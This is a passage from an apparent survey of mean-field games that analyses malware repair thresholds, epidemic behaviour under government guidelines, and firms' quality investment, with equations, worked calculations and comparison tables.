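When the population gets healthier, $z$ falls. The agent's problem depends on $k$ and $z$ only through the factor $k+z$, which multiplies the agent's own infection. Dividing every cost by this factor does not change the best policy, and it gives a problem in which infection costs $x$ and repair costs $\lambda/(k+z)$. A healthier population therefore affects behaviour in the same way as a higher repair cost.

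The threshold must change when repair becomes more expensive. If it stayed the same, an agent at the threshold would lose as much as before by delaying but gain more, since every future repair would also cost more, so it would no longer be indifferent between repairing and waiting. Huang and Ma combine this with the fact that an agent always repairs when repair is nearly free and never does when it is very expensive. Between these extremes, the threshold varies continuously with the cost and never takes the same value twice, so it must rise as the cost rises.

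With the values above, we can calculate from the model that an agent who expects an average infection of 0.45 repairs once its own level reaches 0.34, while one who expects 0.25 waits until 0.65. Protection by others is therefore a strategic substitute for the agent's own, and each agent free-rides by relying partly on the rest of the population to keep the cost of infection low.

This result depends on an assumption that Huang and Ma call positive externalities, meaning that the loss is a product $R_1(x)R_2(z)$ and $R_2$ rises with $z$. If $z$ instead added a separate loss, like the term $-cz$ in the game of firms investing in quality, the thresholds would not change.

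### How much infection a threshold produces

Going the other way, from a threshold to the infection it produces, is a matter of following one machine. Under a threshold policy its history consists of cycles. It starts at 0, climbs in random steps until it passes $\theta$, gets repaired, and returns to 0. With uniform steps, an average cycle lasts $2-\ln(1-\theta)$ dates: one at 0, one above the threshold, and $-\ln(1-\theta)$ in between. In a large population in its long-run pattern, the share of machines at 0 is therefore

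$$\pi_0=\frac{1}{2-\ln(1-\theta)},$$

and this is also the share that get repaired at each date. The remaining machines have density $\pi_0/(1-x)$ below the threshold and $\pi_0/(1-\theta)$ above it. Averaging $x$ over this distribution gives the closed form in Huang and Ma (2019), in *Binary Mean Field Stochastic Games*:

$$z(\theta)=\frac{\tfrac{1-\theta}{2}-\ln(1-\theta)}{2-\ln(1-\theta)} .$$

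Average infection rises from ¼ when the threshold $\theta$ is just above 0 to 1 as $\theta$ approaches 1. Huang and Ma prove that it also rises with the threshold for more general kinds of deterioration. A higher threshold lengthens each cycle by adding dates when the machine is already in a bad state, which raises the average over the cycle.

### One equilibrium

The two results together settle uniqueness. A healthier population leads to a higher threshold, and a higher threshold leads to more infection, so the fixed-point map from expected infection to the infection that results can only go down as its input goes up. Suppose there were two equilibria with different average infection. Agents in the healthier one would use a higher threshold than agents in the other, and would therefore produce more infection, which is a contradiction. (A program that simply alternates between the two steps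 can still overshoot, and for some parameter values it cycles.)

Like the toy game's reward, this one satisfies the weak Lasry–Lions condition, but that condition alone does not prove that the stationary equilibrium is unique. Huang and Ma prove uniqueness using the direction in which each agent responds to the population.

Existence also requires the map to be continuous, because a decreasing function with a jump can go from above the diagonal to below it without meeting it. The jump occurs where the threshold $\theta$ reaches 0. When the threshold is slightly above 0, healthy agents wait and average infection is about ¼, but when it is exactly 0, even healthy agents repair at every date and infection vanishes. Huang and Ma exclude this case by requiring $\lambda>\gamma(k+1)/2$, so that no forecast makes agents repair at every date.

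Their own worked example does not meet the requirement. It has $\lambda=0.5$, and the bound is 0.54. The equilibrium exists all the same, which is easy to check because the uniform case reduces to one equation. Below the threshold, Bellman's equation becomes a differential equation with an exact solution. Substituting that into the condition for indifference gives

$$\lambda=\gamma\,\big(k+z(\theta)\big)\,h(\theta),\qquad h(\theta)=\frac{2}{2-\gamma}-\frac{1-\theta}{2(1-\gamma)}+\frac{\gamma^2(1-\theta)^{2-\gamma}}{2(1-\gamma)(2-\gamma)} .$$

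Both $z(\theta)$ and $h(\theta)$ increase with $\theta$. With $k=0.2$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the right side increases continuously from about 0.20 to 1.96, so every repair cost in that range has exactly one equilibrium threshold.

For $\lambda=0.5$, Huang and Ma's solution has a threshold of 0.4852 and an average infection of 0.3459. An agent with a clean machine expects a lifetime cost of 3.50, and agents repair their machines about once every 2.7 dates. The ten-level version in the 2026 paper on average rewards has a similar equilibrium, with an average severity of 0.317. Agents there rarely repair below a level of 0.5 and nearly always repair above it.

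Huang and Ma's condition matters when repairs are cheap. If $\lambda$ is between 0.09 and 0.20, no threshold policy is an equilibrium. If everyone repairs constantly, infection disappears and owners of clean machines would rather wait, but if they all wait, infection is high enough that they would rather repair. In equilibrium, they randomise, as infected agents do in the toy game. At $\lambda=0.15$, for example, 64% of them repair at each date, all other owners repair too, and average infection is 0.13.

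### When protection costs more

A higher repair cost discourages repairs directly, but the resulting infection makes repairs more valuable. Huang and Ma prove that the direct effect always outweighs the indirect one. If the cost rose and the threshold did not, infection would not rise either, so $\lambda/(k+z)$ would be higher. But a higher ratio means a higher threshold, a contradiction. A higher repair cost therefore raises the threshold, average infection and the lifetime cost from every starting state.

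The single equation above gives the size of the effect for $k=0.2$ and $\gamma=0.9$. Apart from Huang and Ma's row at 0.5, these are calculations and not published results:

| Repair cost $\lambda$ | Equilibrium threshold | Average infection | Share repairing at each date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 45% |
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 41% |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 38% |
| 0.6 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 35% |
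| 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 29% |
| 1.0 | 0.86 | 0.52 | 25% |

Once repair costs more than 1.96, nobody repairs and every machine ends up fully infected.

Free-riding weakens agents' response to a change in the cost of repair. Around $\lambda=0.5$, according to Huang and Ma's sensitivity analysis, each extra 0.01 of cost raises the threshold by about 0.0116 and average infection by about 0.0034. If the agent's forecast of $z$ stayed fixed, the threshold would rise by 0.0168 (again a calculation). The actual rise is smaller because agents react to the extra infection around them, which cancels 31% of the direct effect. When the cost falls, people repair more, but the resulting drop in infection offsets part of the increase.

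### What a planner would choose

A planner would choose a lower threshold than selfish agents do. Subramanian and Mahajan compare the two solutions with agents who start at uniformly random infection levels, and with $z$ fixed at the long-run average for the policy in use. They find the planner's solution by searching over all thresholds. With a policy's lifetime cost written out as a formula, the same search yields these figures for $\lambda=0.5$:

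| Policy | Threshold | Average infection | Share repairing at each date | Lifetime cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody repairs | none | 1 | 0% | 10.91 |
| Equilibrium | 0.485 | 0.346 | 38% | 3.89 |
| Planner's optimum | 0.21 | 0.282 | 45% | 3.76 |
| Everyone always repairs | 0 | 0 | 100% | 5.10 |

The planner tolerates a good deal of infection because the repairs needed to eliminate it would outweigh the benefit. But the optimum has more repairs than the equilibrium, for the same reason as in the toy game. If everyone at the equilibrium lowers their threshold by 0.01, average infection $z$ falls by 0.0029. Each agent's discounted lifetime infection totals 3.58, and the fall in $z$ is multiplied by that total, so each agent saves about 0.010.

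The planner's policy would not last without enforcement. If everyone else repaired at 0.21, an agent would do best to wait until 0.59, later than at the equilibrium, and would cut its own lifetime cost from 3.76 to 3.65.

The planner repairs earlier or later depending on the initial state. Subramanian and Mahajan define the planner's policy as one that is best from every initial state, but no single threshold achieves that here. The best common threshold is 0.21 for agents who start healthy and 0.14 for agents who start fully infected, because the infected agents gain more right away from a lower $z$. If the population starts from the distribution that the policy induces, as in the toy game, the best threshold is 0.16.

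Selfishness causes a modest loss. The price of anarchy is 1.05 with that last starting point and 1.03 with the uniform start. One reason the loss is modest is that the baseline risk $k$ already gives each agent a private motive to repair. If $k$ is zero, the price of anarchy rises to 1.11.

Other models of network security have larger losses. In *A Local Mean Field Analysis of Security Investments in Networks* (2008), each agent decides once whether to buy protection, and infection spreads between neighbours. When protection is complete, agents gain less from investing as more of the others invest, and there is a single equilibrium, as in the malware model. This equilibrium is inefficient at least whenever protection costs more than the loss an unprotected agent would expect if infection could not spread.

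Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, goes further and concludes that strategic agents' security investments are always socially inefficient. He also derives conditions under which every agent's incentives favour better security, but these typically create a coordination problem, with an equilibrium whose price of anarchy is very high. If protection only becomes worthwhile once enough others have it, a population can get stuck without it. This doesn't happen in the malware model, because its agents have the most reason to repair when others don't.

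### A subsidy that closes the gap

Agents would repair sooner if each repair cost them less. Substituting the planner's threshold of 0.21 into the equilibrium equation and solving for the repair cost $\lambda$ gives about 0.31. A subsidy of 0.19 per repair, or 38% of the true cost of 0.50, therefore makes the planner's optimum an equilibrium, and by the uniqueness argument it is the only one.

The subsidy is a transfer, so it does not change what repairs cost society. In the long run, agents repair 45% of machines at each date, so the subsidy costs about 0.085 per agent per date. An equal levy on everyone could pay for it without changing behaviour.

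A planner who ignored how agents react to one another would choose too small a subsidy. At an average infection of 0.346, a repair price of about 0.35 is low enough to make an agent adopt a threshold of 0.21. But once everyone does so, infection falls to 0.282, repairs become less beneficial, and agents wait longer again. The price has to fall to 0.31 to keep the threshold at 0.21. A planner who gave weight to the population's long-run state, and so preferred a threshold of 0.16, would need to lower the price to 0.28.

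The calculation assumes that the planner knows $k$, $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ and that all agents are alike. Huang and Ma suggest studying mixed populations, where some agents care more about their own effort and contribute less to the common good. A single subsidy would then generally be too small for some agents and too large for others.

### Risk without transmission

Agents in this model do not infect one another. The average $z$ appears in the reward but not in the transition rule, so a neglected machine deteriorates at the same rate however many other machines are infected. A repair reduces the penalty other agents face for being infected, but not their chance of infection. This suits a population where the sick compete for care, or where a broken machine matters more if the spare ones are broken too. It suits malware and influenza less well, although they are the model's standard illustrations.

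Leaving out transmission affects the conclusions. Because infection arises independently in each machine, it never dies out while owners of clean machines wait, and average infection cannot fall below ¼. With vaccination, an outbreak fades on its own once enough people are protected, but this model has no such threshold. Adding transmission may also mean that the equilibrium is no longer unique, since the epidemic model of Magnino and colleagues, which includes transmission, can have more than one.

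Free-riding could also become weaker if infection spread from machine to machine. A clean laboratory would reduce the danger to a neglected computer, which is a reason to skip repairs, but it would also keep a repaired computer clean for longer, which makes each repair more useful. In the malware model, a repair always keeps a computer clean for the same amount of time, so only the reason to skip it remains.

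Protection does not last in this model either. One time step after a repair, a machine is on average half infected again, whereas a vaccine or a firewall keeps working. *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a cybersecurity model that treats defence and infection separately. Each computer is in one of four states, since it is either defended or undefended and either infected or susceptible. In this version, a central planner, such as a large company or a state, decides whether to change each computer's level of defence, so nobody can free-ride. Each change takes effect after a random delay.

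## How do people and governments respond to each other in an epidemic?

In the malware model, a neighbour's neglected computer makes infection worse for you but no more likely. In an epidemic, the chance of falling ill depends on how many people are already ill. People therefore become more careful as an outbreak grows and relax as it fades. A government that overlooks this will misjudge the effect of its policies.

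### When contact stops being worth the risk

In the susceptible–infected–susceptible game, recovery brings no immunity, so people can fall ill repeatedly. The epidemic model of Magnino and colleagues is a game of this kind. An activity level $u$ gives a reward of $u$ and an infection risk of $\beta u z$. Illness reduces the reward by $C$ per date and ends with probability $\nu$. Infected people's activity does not affect anyone else's risk, so they always choose $u=1$.

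Let $D=V(0)-V(1)$ be the value a person loses by falling ill. Bellman's equations are

$$V(0)=\max_u\big\{u+\gamma\,[V(0)-\beta u z D]\big\},\qquad V(1)=1-C+\gamma\,[\nu V(0)+(1-\nu)V(1)].$$

An extra unit of activity earns 1 today and costs $\gamma\beta zD$ in expected future losses. A susceptible person therefore chooses full activity if $\gamma\beta zD<1$ and stays at home if $\gamma\beta zD>1$. When the two sides are equal, going out is worth no more than staying at home forever, so $V(0)=0$. The second equation then gives $D=(C-1)/(1-\gamma(1-\nu))$, and people are indifferent when the infected share is

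$$z^*=\frac{1-\gamma(1-\nu)}{\gamma\beta\,(C-1)} .$$

With the same values as before ($\beta=0.5$, $\nu=0.1$, $C=5$ and $\gamma=0.9$), the loss from falling ill is 21.1, and the formula gives the infected share of 10.6% quoted earlier. Below that share, everyone goes out and the disease spreads, while above it everyone stays at home and the disease recedes. The share is steady when new infections balance recoveries, so $(1-z)\beta u=\nu$, which requires susceptible people to average 22% of full activity.

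If people took no notice of the epidemic and kept to full activity, 80% would be infected. The same formulas show what several policies would do to the long-run infected share, both for people who comply with the rules but otherwise ignore the disease and for people who react to it. (All the figures are calculations, and they leave aside the equilibrium in which nobody is infected.)

| Policy | People only comply | People react |
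|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 10.6% |
| Susceptible people limited to half of full activity | 60% | 10.6% |
| Masks halve $\beta$ | 60% | 21.1% |
| Treatment doubles $\nu$ | 60% | 15.6% |
| Charge of 0.5 per unit of susceptible people's activity | 80% | 5.3% |

The limit has no effect when people react, because they already average well below it. Masks do harm because they make each contact safer, so people go out more until the risk per outing returns to the level where they are indifferent. Their activity rises from 22% to 51%, but a susceptible person's lifetime value is still zero, and twice as many people are ill. The charge works because it lowers the benefit of going out rather than the danger.

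Self-interested people in this game go out only slightly too much. Their activity averages 22%, and the infection would slowly die out at 20%, but no individual has a reason to cut back by those two percentage points.

These reactions are extreme because each unit of activity is worth the same as the last, so people will change their activity by any amount when the risk shifts. If the first few contacts matter more than later ones, people still react, but less strongly.

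### An epidemic that runs its course

The stationary calculation leaves out the beginning and end of an outbreak. Cui and Koeppl (2021), in *Approximately Solving Mean Field Games via Entropy-Regularized Deep Reinforcement Learning*, study a similar game that lasts 50 dates and starts with 60% of people infected. Each date of illness lowers a person's reward by 1, and each date of distancing lowers it by 0.5. Distancing fully prevents infection, while going out carries an infection risk of 0.81 times the infected share. Infected people recover with probability 0.3 on each date.

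In the approximate equilibrium that Cui and Koeppl compute, all susceptible people keep their distance at first. Infection falls until distancing and going out are equally good. By the same reasoning as above, this happens when about 37% are infected. Near the end of the game nobody distances, because the benefit would come after the game ends.

When recovery brings immunity, the population has three groups: susceptible, infected and recovered. *Modeling Epidemic Spread with Strategic Vaccination and Socialization* (Liu and Dayanıklı, 2026) studies such a population, where people choose how much contact to have and how hard to seek vaccination. A public health authority sets guidelines $\ell_S$, $\ell_I$ and $\ell_R$ for the contact level of each group, where 1 means normal life. People may ignore the guidelines, but the model penalizes them for deviating. Per unit of time, the total penalty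 is $c(\ell_S-u)^2+c_v v$ for a susceptible person with contact level $u$ and vaccination effort $v$ (between 0 and 1), $(\ell_I-u)^2+C$ for an infected person, and $(\ell_R-u)^2$ for a recovered person.

Infected and recovered people gain nothing by deviating, since their own contact no longer affects their health, so they follow the guidelines exactly. The epidemic then develops according to the forward equation

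$$\dot\mu_S=-\beta u\,\ell_I\mu_I\,\mu_S-\kappa v\,\mu_S,\qquad \dot\mu_I=\beta u\,\ell_I\mu_I\,\mu_S-\nu\mu_I,$$

where $\mu_S$ and $\mu_I$ are the susceptible and infected shares, a dot marks the rate of change, $\nu$ is now a recovery rate and $\kappa$ is the speed at which effort leads to immunity. Everyone else has recovered or been vaccinated. The equation starts from the known shares on day 0 and runs forward.

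The individual's choice comes from an equation that runs the other way. Let $W_S$ and $W_I$ be the lowest cost that a susceptible and an infected person can expect from now until the last day, $T$. Recovered people have no further costs. Then

$$-\dot W_S=\min_{u,v}\big\{c(\ell_S-u)^2+c_v v+\beta u\,\ell_I\mu_I\,(W_I-W_S)-\kappa v\,W_S\big\},\qquad -\dot W_I=C-\nu W_I .$$

Both costs are zero on the last day, so this backward equation starts at $T$ and works towards the present. Minimising over $u$ and $v$ gives the behaviour of a susceptible person:

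$$u=\ell_S-\frac{\beta\,\ell_I\mu_I\,(W_I-W_S)}{2c},\qquad v=1\ \text{if}\ \kappa W_S>c_v,\ \text{otherwise}\ 0 .$$

People cut their contact below the guideline by an amount that grows with the number of infected people and with the harm from infection. In the main simulation, $\beta=0.4$, $c=1$ and all guidelines are 0.9. With these values, if 10% are infected and falling ill adds 4 to a person's expected costs, the calculated contact level drops from 0.90 to 0.83.

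Neither equation can be solved alone. The forward one needs $u$ and $v$, which depend on $W$, and the backward one needs $\mu_I$. Liu and Dayanıklı solve them by fixed-point iteration:

1. Guess the whole course of the epidemic and the expected costs on every day.
2. Work out everyone's behaviour from the guess and run the forward equation from day 0 to get a new epidemic.
3. Run the backward equation from the last day, given the new epidemic, to get new expected costs.
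4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until successive rounds differ by less than a set tolerance.

The procedure is the time-varying form of the fixed-point map. It converges more easily because contact responds smoothly to the forecast. Plain iteration does not converge in Cui and Koeppl's game, where each person either goes out or stays home.

### Vaccinate, keep away, or both

In equilibrium, people seek vaccination at the maximum rate until a certain day and then stop for good. Liu and Dayanıklı prove this by considering the moment when $W_S$ equals $c_v/\kappa$, the level at which vaccination is just worth its cost. The benefit and cost of vaccination then cancel in the backward equation, and the remaining terms, the cost of distancing and the risk of infection, are positive, so $W_S$ must be falling. It can therefore cross this level only once, because a second crossing would have to be upward.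 Intuitively, the remaining danger to a susceptible person shrinks as the end approaches.

The abrupt stop complicates the proof that an equilibrium exists. Liu and Dayanıklı fix a stopping day, solve both equations for it, and find the day on which people would then want to stop. The second day depends continuously on the first, so the two are equal for some choice of the first, which gives an equilibrium. The proof requires a short enough horizon and a vaccination cost below the infection cost, and it does not show that the equilibrium is unique.

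In an earlier vaccination game by Doncel, Gast and Gaujal, which Liu and Dayanıklı extend, selfish people also stop vaccinating sooner than a planner would choose. The earlier game does not include distancing.

The main simulation covers 80 days, with 1% of people infected at the start, an average illness of seven days and a vaccination rate of $\kappa=0.005$ per day. At that rate, someone who sought vaccination on all 80 days and avoided infection would have only a 33% chance of becoming immune through it (calculated from $\kappa$), so much of the reduction in infections must come from distancing.

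Liu and Dayanıklı also add a penalty for worry that grows with the infected share and applies to susceptible and infected people but not to recovered people. Worried people seek vaccination for longer, but they also have more contact, and slightly more of them become infected. The difference between $W_S$ and $W_I$ explains the extra contact. An infected person soon recovers and stops worrying, while a susceptible person may worry for the rest of the epidemic. Worry therefore makes being susceptible worse compared with being infected, so people have less reason to keep away from others. A model in which people feared infection itself more strongly would predict the opposite.

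The simulations then vary the guidelines for susceptible people ($\ell_S$) and infected people ($\ell_I$) between 0.3 and 0.9. According to Liu and Dayanıklı, the size and date of the peak depend mainly on the guideline for infected people. With $\ell_I$ around 0.4, the outbreak is suppressed for nearly every value of $\ell_S$, but with $\ell_I$ around 0.7, $\ell_S$ has to be below about 0.6. The forward equation implies, however, that each case at the start of an outbreak leads to about $2.8\,\ell_S\ell_I$ new ones, so the two guidelines matter equally for early growth. A stronger argument for restricting infected people, which Liu and Dayanıklı also make, is that it affects far fewer people, since at the start 1% of the population is infected and 99% is susceptible.

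Another simulation uses three income groups, with parameters based on a survey in Illinois. Poorer people face higher infection and vaccination costs and a higher transmission rate. They have less contact with others and stop seeking vaccination sooner, but still have the highest infection rates. When the cost of vaccination is low for every group, everyone seeks it for longer, especially the poorest, and infection falls even though people have more contact.

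In this simulation, lowering the guideline for infected people from 0.9 to 0.6 suppresses the outbreak, so people have more contact and nobody seeks vaccination. An official who predicted the rule's effect from past vaccination rates would overestimate how well protected people are.

### The government as leader

So far the guidelines have been given from outside. In a leader–follower game, also called a Stackelberg game, the government chooses them, knowing that people will respond with an equilibrium of their own. If $\ell$ stands for the policy and $\mu^*(\ell)$ for the equilibrium distribution it leads to, the government solves

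$$\min_{\ell}\ J_G\big(\ell,\mu^*(\ell)\big).$$

The government here can only change people's incentives, whereas the planner in earlier sections could dictate their behaviour. The subsidy in the malware model is a simple example of such a change.

In *Optimal incentives to mitigate epidemics* (Aurell, Carmona and colleagues, 2020), the government sets guidelines with a penalty for deviating and makes a payment to each person at the end, which can depend on their health history. People may reject the scheme if their expected cost under it exceeds a set limit. Those who accept agree to the penalties and payments but can still deviate from the guidelines.

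Aurell and colleagues search for the government's best policy without solving the population's game again for every policy it considers. They do this by rewriting a person's expected remaining cost, which is normally calculated backward from the final payment. They let the government choose the cost's starting level and how much it changes when the person's health changes, and then set the final payment to match the cost's value at the end. The whole calculation then runs forward in time, and one optimisation replaces two nested ones. Neural networks represent the government's choices and are trained on simulated populations. In test cases that could be solved almost exactly with equations, the results agreed closely with those solutions.

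Before letting the government optimise its policy, Aurell and colleagues compared four fixed cases over 50 days, starting with 10% of people infected. In the first, everyone keeps normal contact. In the second, people react to the epidemic, but the guidelines still recommend normal life. The other two cases have a lockdown, either in the first 10 days or after day 40. Outside the lockdown, the recommended contact level for infected people is 0.9. Infection is highest with normal contact, lower when people react, lower still with the late lockdown, and lowest with the early one. The early lockdown prevents a peak around day 15 but leads to another around day 28.

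People's own caution has only a small effect in this comparison, because the penalty for deviating is high. Calculations from the model's formulas show infection peaking at 27.6% if nobody reacts, and susceptible people never cutting contact by more than 7% on their own. The case for early action is also weaker than the ranking suggests. The late lockdown starts long after the main peak, so most of its advantage over no lockdown must come from the stricter guideline for infected people, which applies from the first day. The game also stops on day 50, so any infections the early lockdown delays past that date do not count.

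In a larger model that adds incubation and death, the government does optimise, and people who do not feel safe enough choose less contact than it recommends.

### Spending a limited budget

Liu and Dayanıklı (2026), in *Epidemic Control using Stackelberg Mean Field Game with Budget Constraint*, make money part of the government's problem. The government sets the three guidelines and also the vaccination rate $v$, which people no longer choose. It commits to a schedule for all 70 days at the outset. Its budget $B$ starts at 1 and falls according to

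$$\dot B=-\sum_{e}m_e(1-\ell_e)\,\mu_e-m_v\,v\,\mu_S ,$$

where $e$ runs over the three groups. Strict guidelines therefore cost more when they apply to more people. The government may overspend, but it pays a penalty equal to the square of the final deficit. Smaller penalties apply to infection and to departing from the levels that health authorities recommend.

To solve the game, Liu and Dayanıklı treat the three population shares, the three expected costs and the budget as the government's state variables. Each variable has a shadow price, which measures how much a small change in it would alter the government's total cost. The shadow prices of the population shares are solved backward in time. Those of people's expected costs are solved forward, because expected costs are fixed at the end of the game, not the start. The shadow price of the budget is constant, and it is zero unless the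 government ends in deficit. A fixed-point iteration solves the whole system in repeated rounds and updates the policy at the end of each one.

Liu and Dayanıklı prove that this system has a unique solution if the horizon is short enough. The solution satisfies conditions that any optimal policy must meet, but this does not prove that it is optimal. In practice, the iteration can have problems when the initial budget is very small or vaccination is very expensive.

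Infection stays visibly lower under the computed policy than under either of two fixed policies, one nearly unregulated and one that follows the recommended levels exactly. Under the computed policy, the government spends heavily on vaccination at the start, spends less on distancing than under the recommended levels, and ends with a much smaller deficit. Susceptible people still reduce their contact below the guideline when infection is high.

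At the recommended guidelines, distancing adds 0.020 per day to the government's cost for each susceptible person and 0.005 for each recovered one, while each vaccination adds 0.5. Vaccinating a susceptible person therefore saves 0.015 per day and offsets its own cost in about 33 days, even if it prevents no infection. Each infection adds about 1.0, because the guideline for infected people is strict and illness lasts 12.5 days on average. On these figures, vaccination is worthwhile early but not late, which fits the declining schedule that Liu and Dayanıklı find.

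Concern about illness itself has almost no effect. If 30% of the population were infected on every one of the 70 days, the infection penalty would total 0.006, less than the penalty for a deficit of 0.1. All these figures are calculated from the published parameters. The finding that acting early is worthwhile therefore depends heavily on the assumed penalties, and Liu and Dayanıklı note that their results depend strongly on the parameters.

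### Learning the government's policy

The methods above need the equations of the epidemic, but reinforcement learning could in principle find a policy from simulated experience alone. *Learning in Stackelberg Mean Field Games* (Zeng, Evans and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that updates the leader's policy, a typical follower's policy and an estimate of the population distribution at every step. Earlier methods recomputed the followers' equilibrium each time the leader's policy changed. In the new algorithm, the follower's policy changes fastest, the population estimate more slowly and the leader's policy slowest, so the followers stay close to equilibrium as the leader's policy changes.

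The algorithm's error after $k$ steps shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{k}$. It reaches a policy that no small change would improve, though a very different policy might be better. Zeng and colleagues name epidemic control as an application, but their experiments use economic examples.

The algorithm's main assumption may not hold in epidemics. At each step, the leader estimates how changing its policy would affect its reward if the population stayed fixed, and the algorithm relies on this estimate being a good enough guide to the full effect. But a stricter guideline benefits a government only by changing the infected share of the population, so with that share held fixed, the guideline can only lower the government's reward. A government that learned this way could loosen its rules when it should tighten them, unless its own state tracked the epidemic.

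## How do firms invest when profits depend on the average quality in the market?

A firm with better rivals usually gains less from improving its own product, so it invests less. This makes quality a strategic substitute, like protection in the malware model. But computer users benefit when others protect themselves, so they repair less than would be best for them as a group. Firms lose when rivals improve, so they tend to invest more than would maximise their joint profits. Better rivals do not discourage investment in every model of quality competition, and the effect is almost absent from a test game that machine-learning researchers often reuse.

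### The quality ladder

Economists usually start from Pakes and McGuire's 1994 quality-ladder model, which belongs to a broader framework by Ericson and Pakes. Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan (2021) write in *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* that this framework covers most applied work on competition over time. At each date a firm chooses a price, which affects only that date's profit, and an investment, which affects the quality of its product from the next date on.

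In the usual version, quality $x$ is a whole number. An investment of $a$ raises it by one step with probability $a/(a_0+a)$, where $a_0$ is the amount that succeeds half the time. Returns to spending diminish: three times $a_0$ raises the chance only to three quarters. The product also loses a step with probability $\delta$ as it ages, so a firm that stops investing slides down the ladder. Its reward is

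$$r(x,a,\mu)=R(x,\mu)-\lambda a ,$$

where $R$ is the profit left after firms have competed on price. It rises with the firm's own quality and falls when rivals' products are better.

The traditional solution is a Markov perfect equilibrium, in which each firm's investment depends on the current quality of every product in the market. This is hard to compute. Aguirregabiria and colleagues note that ten firms with 20 possible quality levels each have more than 10 trillion joint states, and that the model generally has several equilibria.

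### Responding to the long-run industry

Oblivious equilibrium avoids this problem because each firm tracks only its own quality and assumes the rest of the industry stays at its long-run average. With 20 quality levels, a firm has 20 states. The equilibrium is a fixed point, as in a stationary mean-field game, but the market has finitely many firms.

The assumption is reasonable if firms' individual luck averages out, with about as many products improving as declining. Weintraub and colleagues showed that oblivious equilibrium approaches Markov perfect equilibrium as the market and the number of firms grow, for a class of models that includes a quality game.

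When shocks hit the whole market, a firm that knows only current demand can misjudge its competition. Aguirregabiria and colleagues compare a shrinking city, such as Cleveland, with a growing one, such as Austin. Even if the two have the same population today, the shrinking city may have many more firms, because they entered when it was larger. One remedy is to let firms also track a few totals, such as the number of active firms and their combined capacity. These totals can be enough to calculate today's profit but not future profit, because two industries with the same total capacity may develop differently.

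### When a firm grows too large to ignore

Averaging out also fails if one firm is large enough to matter by itself. *Equilibria of Dynamic Games with Many Players* (Adlakha, Johari and Weintraub, 2010) studies equilibria with a light tail, where very large firms are so rare that even together they have almost no influence on anyone's profit. Earlier work had shown that a light-tailed equilibrium is a good approximation for a large market, but researchers had to compute the equilibrium before they could check its tail. The paper gives conditions on the rules of the game under which an equilibrium exists and every equilibrium has a light tail.

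The key condition in the quality ladder is diminishing returns, meaning that each further step of quality adds less profit than the last. A firm high on the ladder therefore has little reason to invest, and depreciation tends to lower its quality. Suppose that above some level a firm moves up with probability 0.1 and down with probability 0.3. In the long run, the number of firms climbing from each level to the next equals the number falling back, so each level holds a third as many firms as the one below. Ten levels above the starting level, there is one firm for about every 59,000 at the starting level.

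With increasing returns, a bigger lead makes the next improvement more valuable, so the leader invests more and moves further ahead. Its quality may grow indefinitely, in which case the industry has no long-run distribution of quality. Adlakha and colleagues can detect this because they put no upper limit on quality. In a model with a maximum quality, an equilibrium may exist only because the leading firms collect at that maximum.

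When the same conditions hold, a large market has many small firms and no dominant one. Adlakha and colleagues find similar requirements for markets where firms benefit from one another's research or become more efficient with experience. In both cases, the benefits must diminish. Markets that break the conditions may become concentrated, but the theorems do not prove that they will.

### Why better rivals lead to a single equilibrium

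A light tail does not guarantee that there is only one equilibrium. The theorem of Light and Weintraub does, if a firm's chance of moving up rises with its own state and falls when its rivals are stronger. Their capacity game gives an example of the dynamics they have in mind. A firm's capacity at the next date is

$$x'=\big((1-\delta)x+k(a)\big)\zeta ,$$

where $k$ rises with investment and $\zeta$ is a random shock. Existing capacity wears out at rate $\delta$ but still gives a larger firm a head start.

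These properties rule out a second equilibrium. Suppose there were two, with stronger rivals in market B than in market A, and that one firm in each market started with the same quality. The firm in B would invest less, so it would likely be behind at the next date. Because lower quality today means lower quality tomorrow, it would stay behind, and its long-run distribution would be weaker than that of the firm in A. But each firm is typical of its market, so rivals in B would have to be weaker than in A, which is a contradiction. The argument also requires that each firm's long-run distribution not depend on where it started, which depreciation normally ensures.

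Uniqueness matters because economists use these models to predict the effects of a policy. If there are several equilibria, the prediction may depend on which one the algorithm finds. Light and Weintraub also derive the direction in which the equilibrium moves when the investment cost or the discount factor changes. Their reasoning resembles the argument about repair costs in the malware model. If investment became more expensive and average quality rose anyway, each firm would face both higher costs and stronger rivals. It would then invest less, and average quality would fall, which contradicts the assumption that it rose.

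### A benchmark in which rivals hardly matter

The best-known investment game in the reinforcement-learning literature is the one with 100 firms by Subramanian and Mahajan, who adapted it from the work of Weintraub and colleagues. Each firm sells three products with qualities between 0 and 1 and decides separately for each whether to invest. According to their description, an investment moves quality a random part of the way from its current value to 1, and only half as far if average quality $z$ is at or above a level $q=0.4$:

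$$x'=\begin{cases}x+\omega(1-x) & \text{if } a=1 \text{ and } z<q,\\ x+\tfrac12\omega(1-x) & \text{if } a=1 \text{ and } z\ge q,\\ x & \text{if } a=0,\end{cases}$$

with $\omega$ uniform between 0 and 1. The reward is $dx-cz-\lambda a$, in which the term $-cz$, as explained earlier, has no effect on investment. The average therefore matters to firms only if it crosses $q$.

The effect of $q$ is easy to calculate for the first product, with $d=0.31$, $c=0.21$, $\lambda=0.2$ and $\gamma=0.9$. Because quality never falls, one unit of it is worth $d/(1-\gamma)=3.1$ over a lifetime. If $z\ge q$, an investment adds $(1-x)/4$ on average from the next date on, so it is worth

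$$0.9\times3.1\times\frac{1-x}{4}=0.70\,(1-x),$$

which exceeds the cost of 0.2 when $x$ is below 0.71. If $z<q$, improvements are twice as large, and firms invest up to 0.86. Better rivals would therefore discourage investment, but only by pushing the average across a single line.

In the published set-up, average quality never crosses the 0.4 threshold. Firms start with qualities spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the average starts at 0.5, and it cannot fall because quality does not depreciate. Improvements are therefore half-sized at every date, whatever firms do. Apart from each firm's small weight in the average, the game is 100 separate single-agent problems.

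Because quality does not depreciate, the game also has more than one stationary equilibrium. Each firm invests until its quality passes 0.71 and then stops for good, so any distribution in which every firm is above 0.71 is a stationary equilibrium. The average quality can be anywhere from 0.71 to 1, and the equilibrium the market reaches depends on where it started. In a quality ladder, firms would have to keep investing to maintain their quality.

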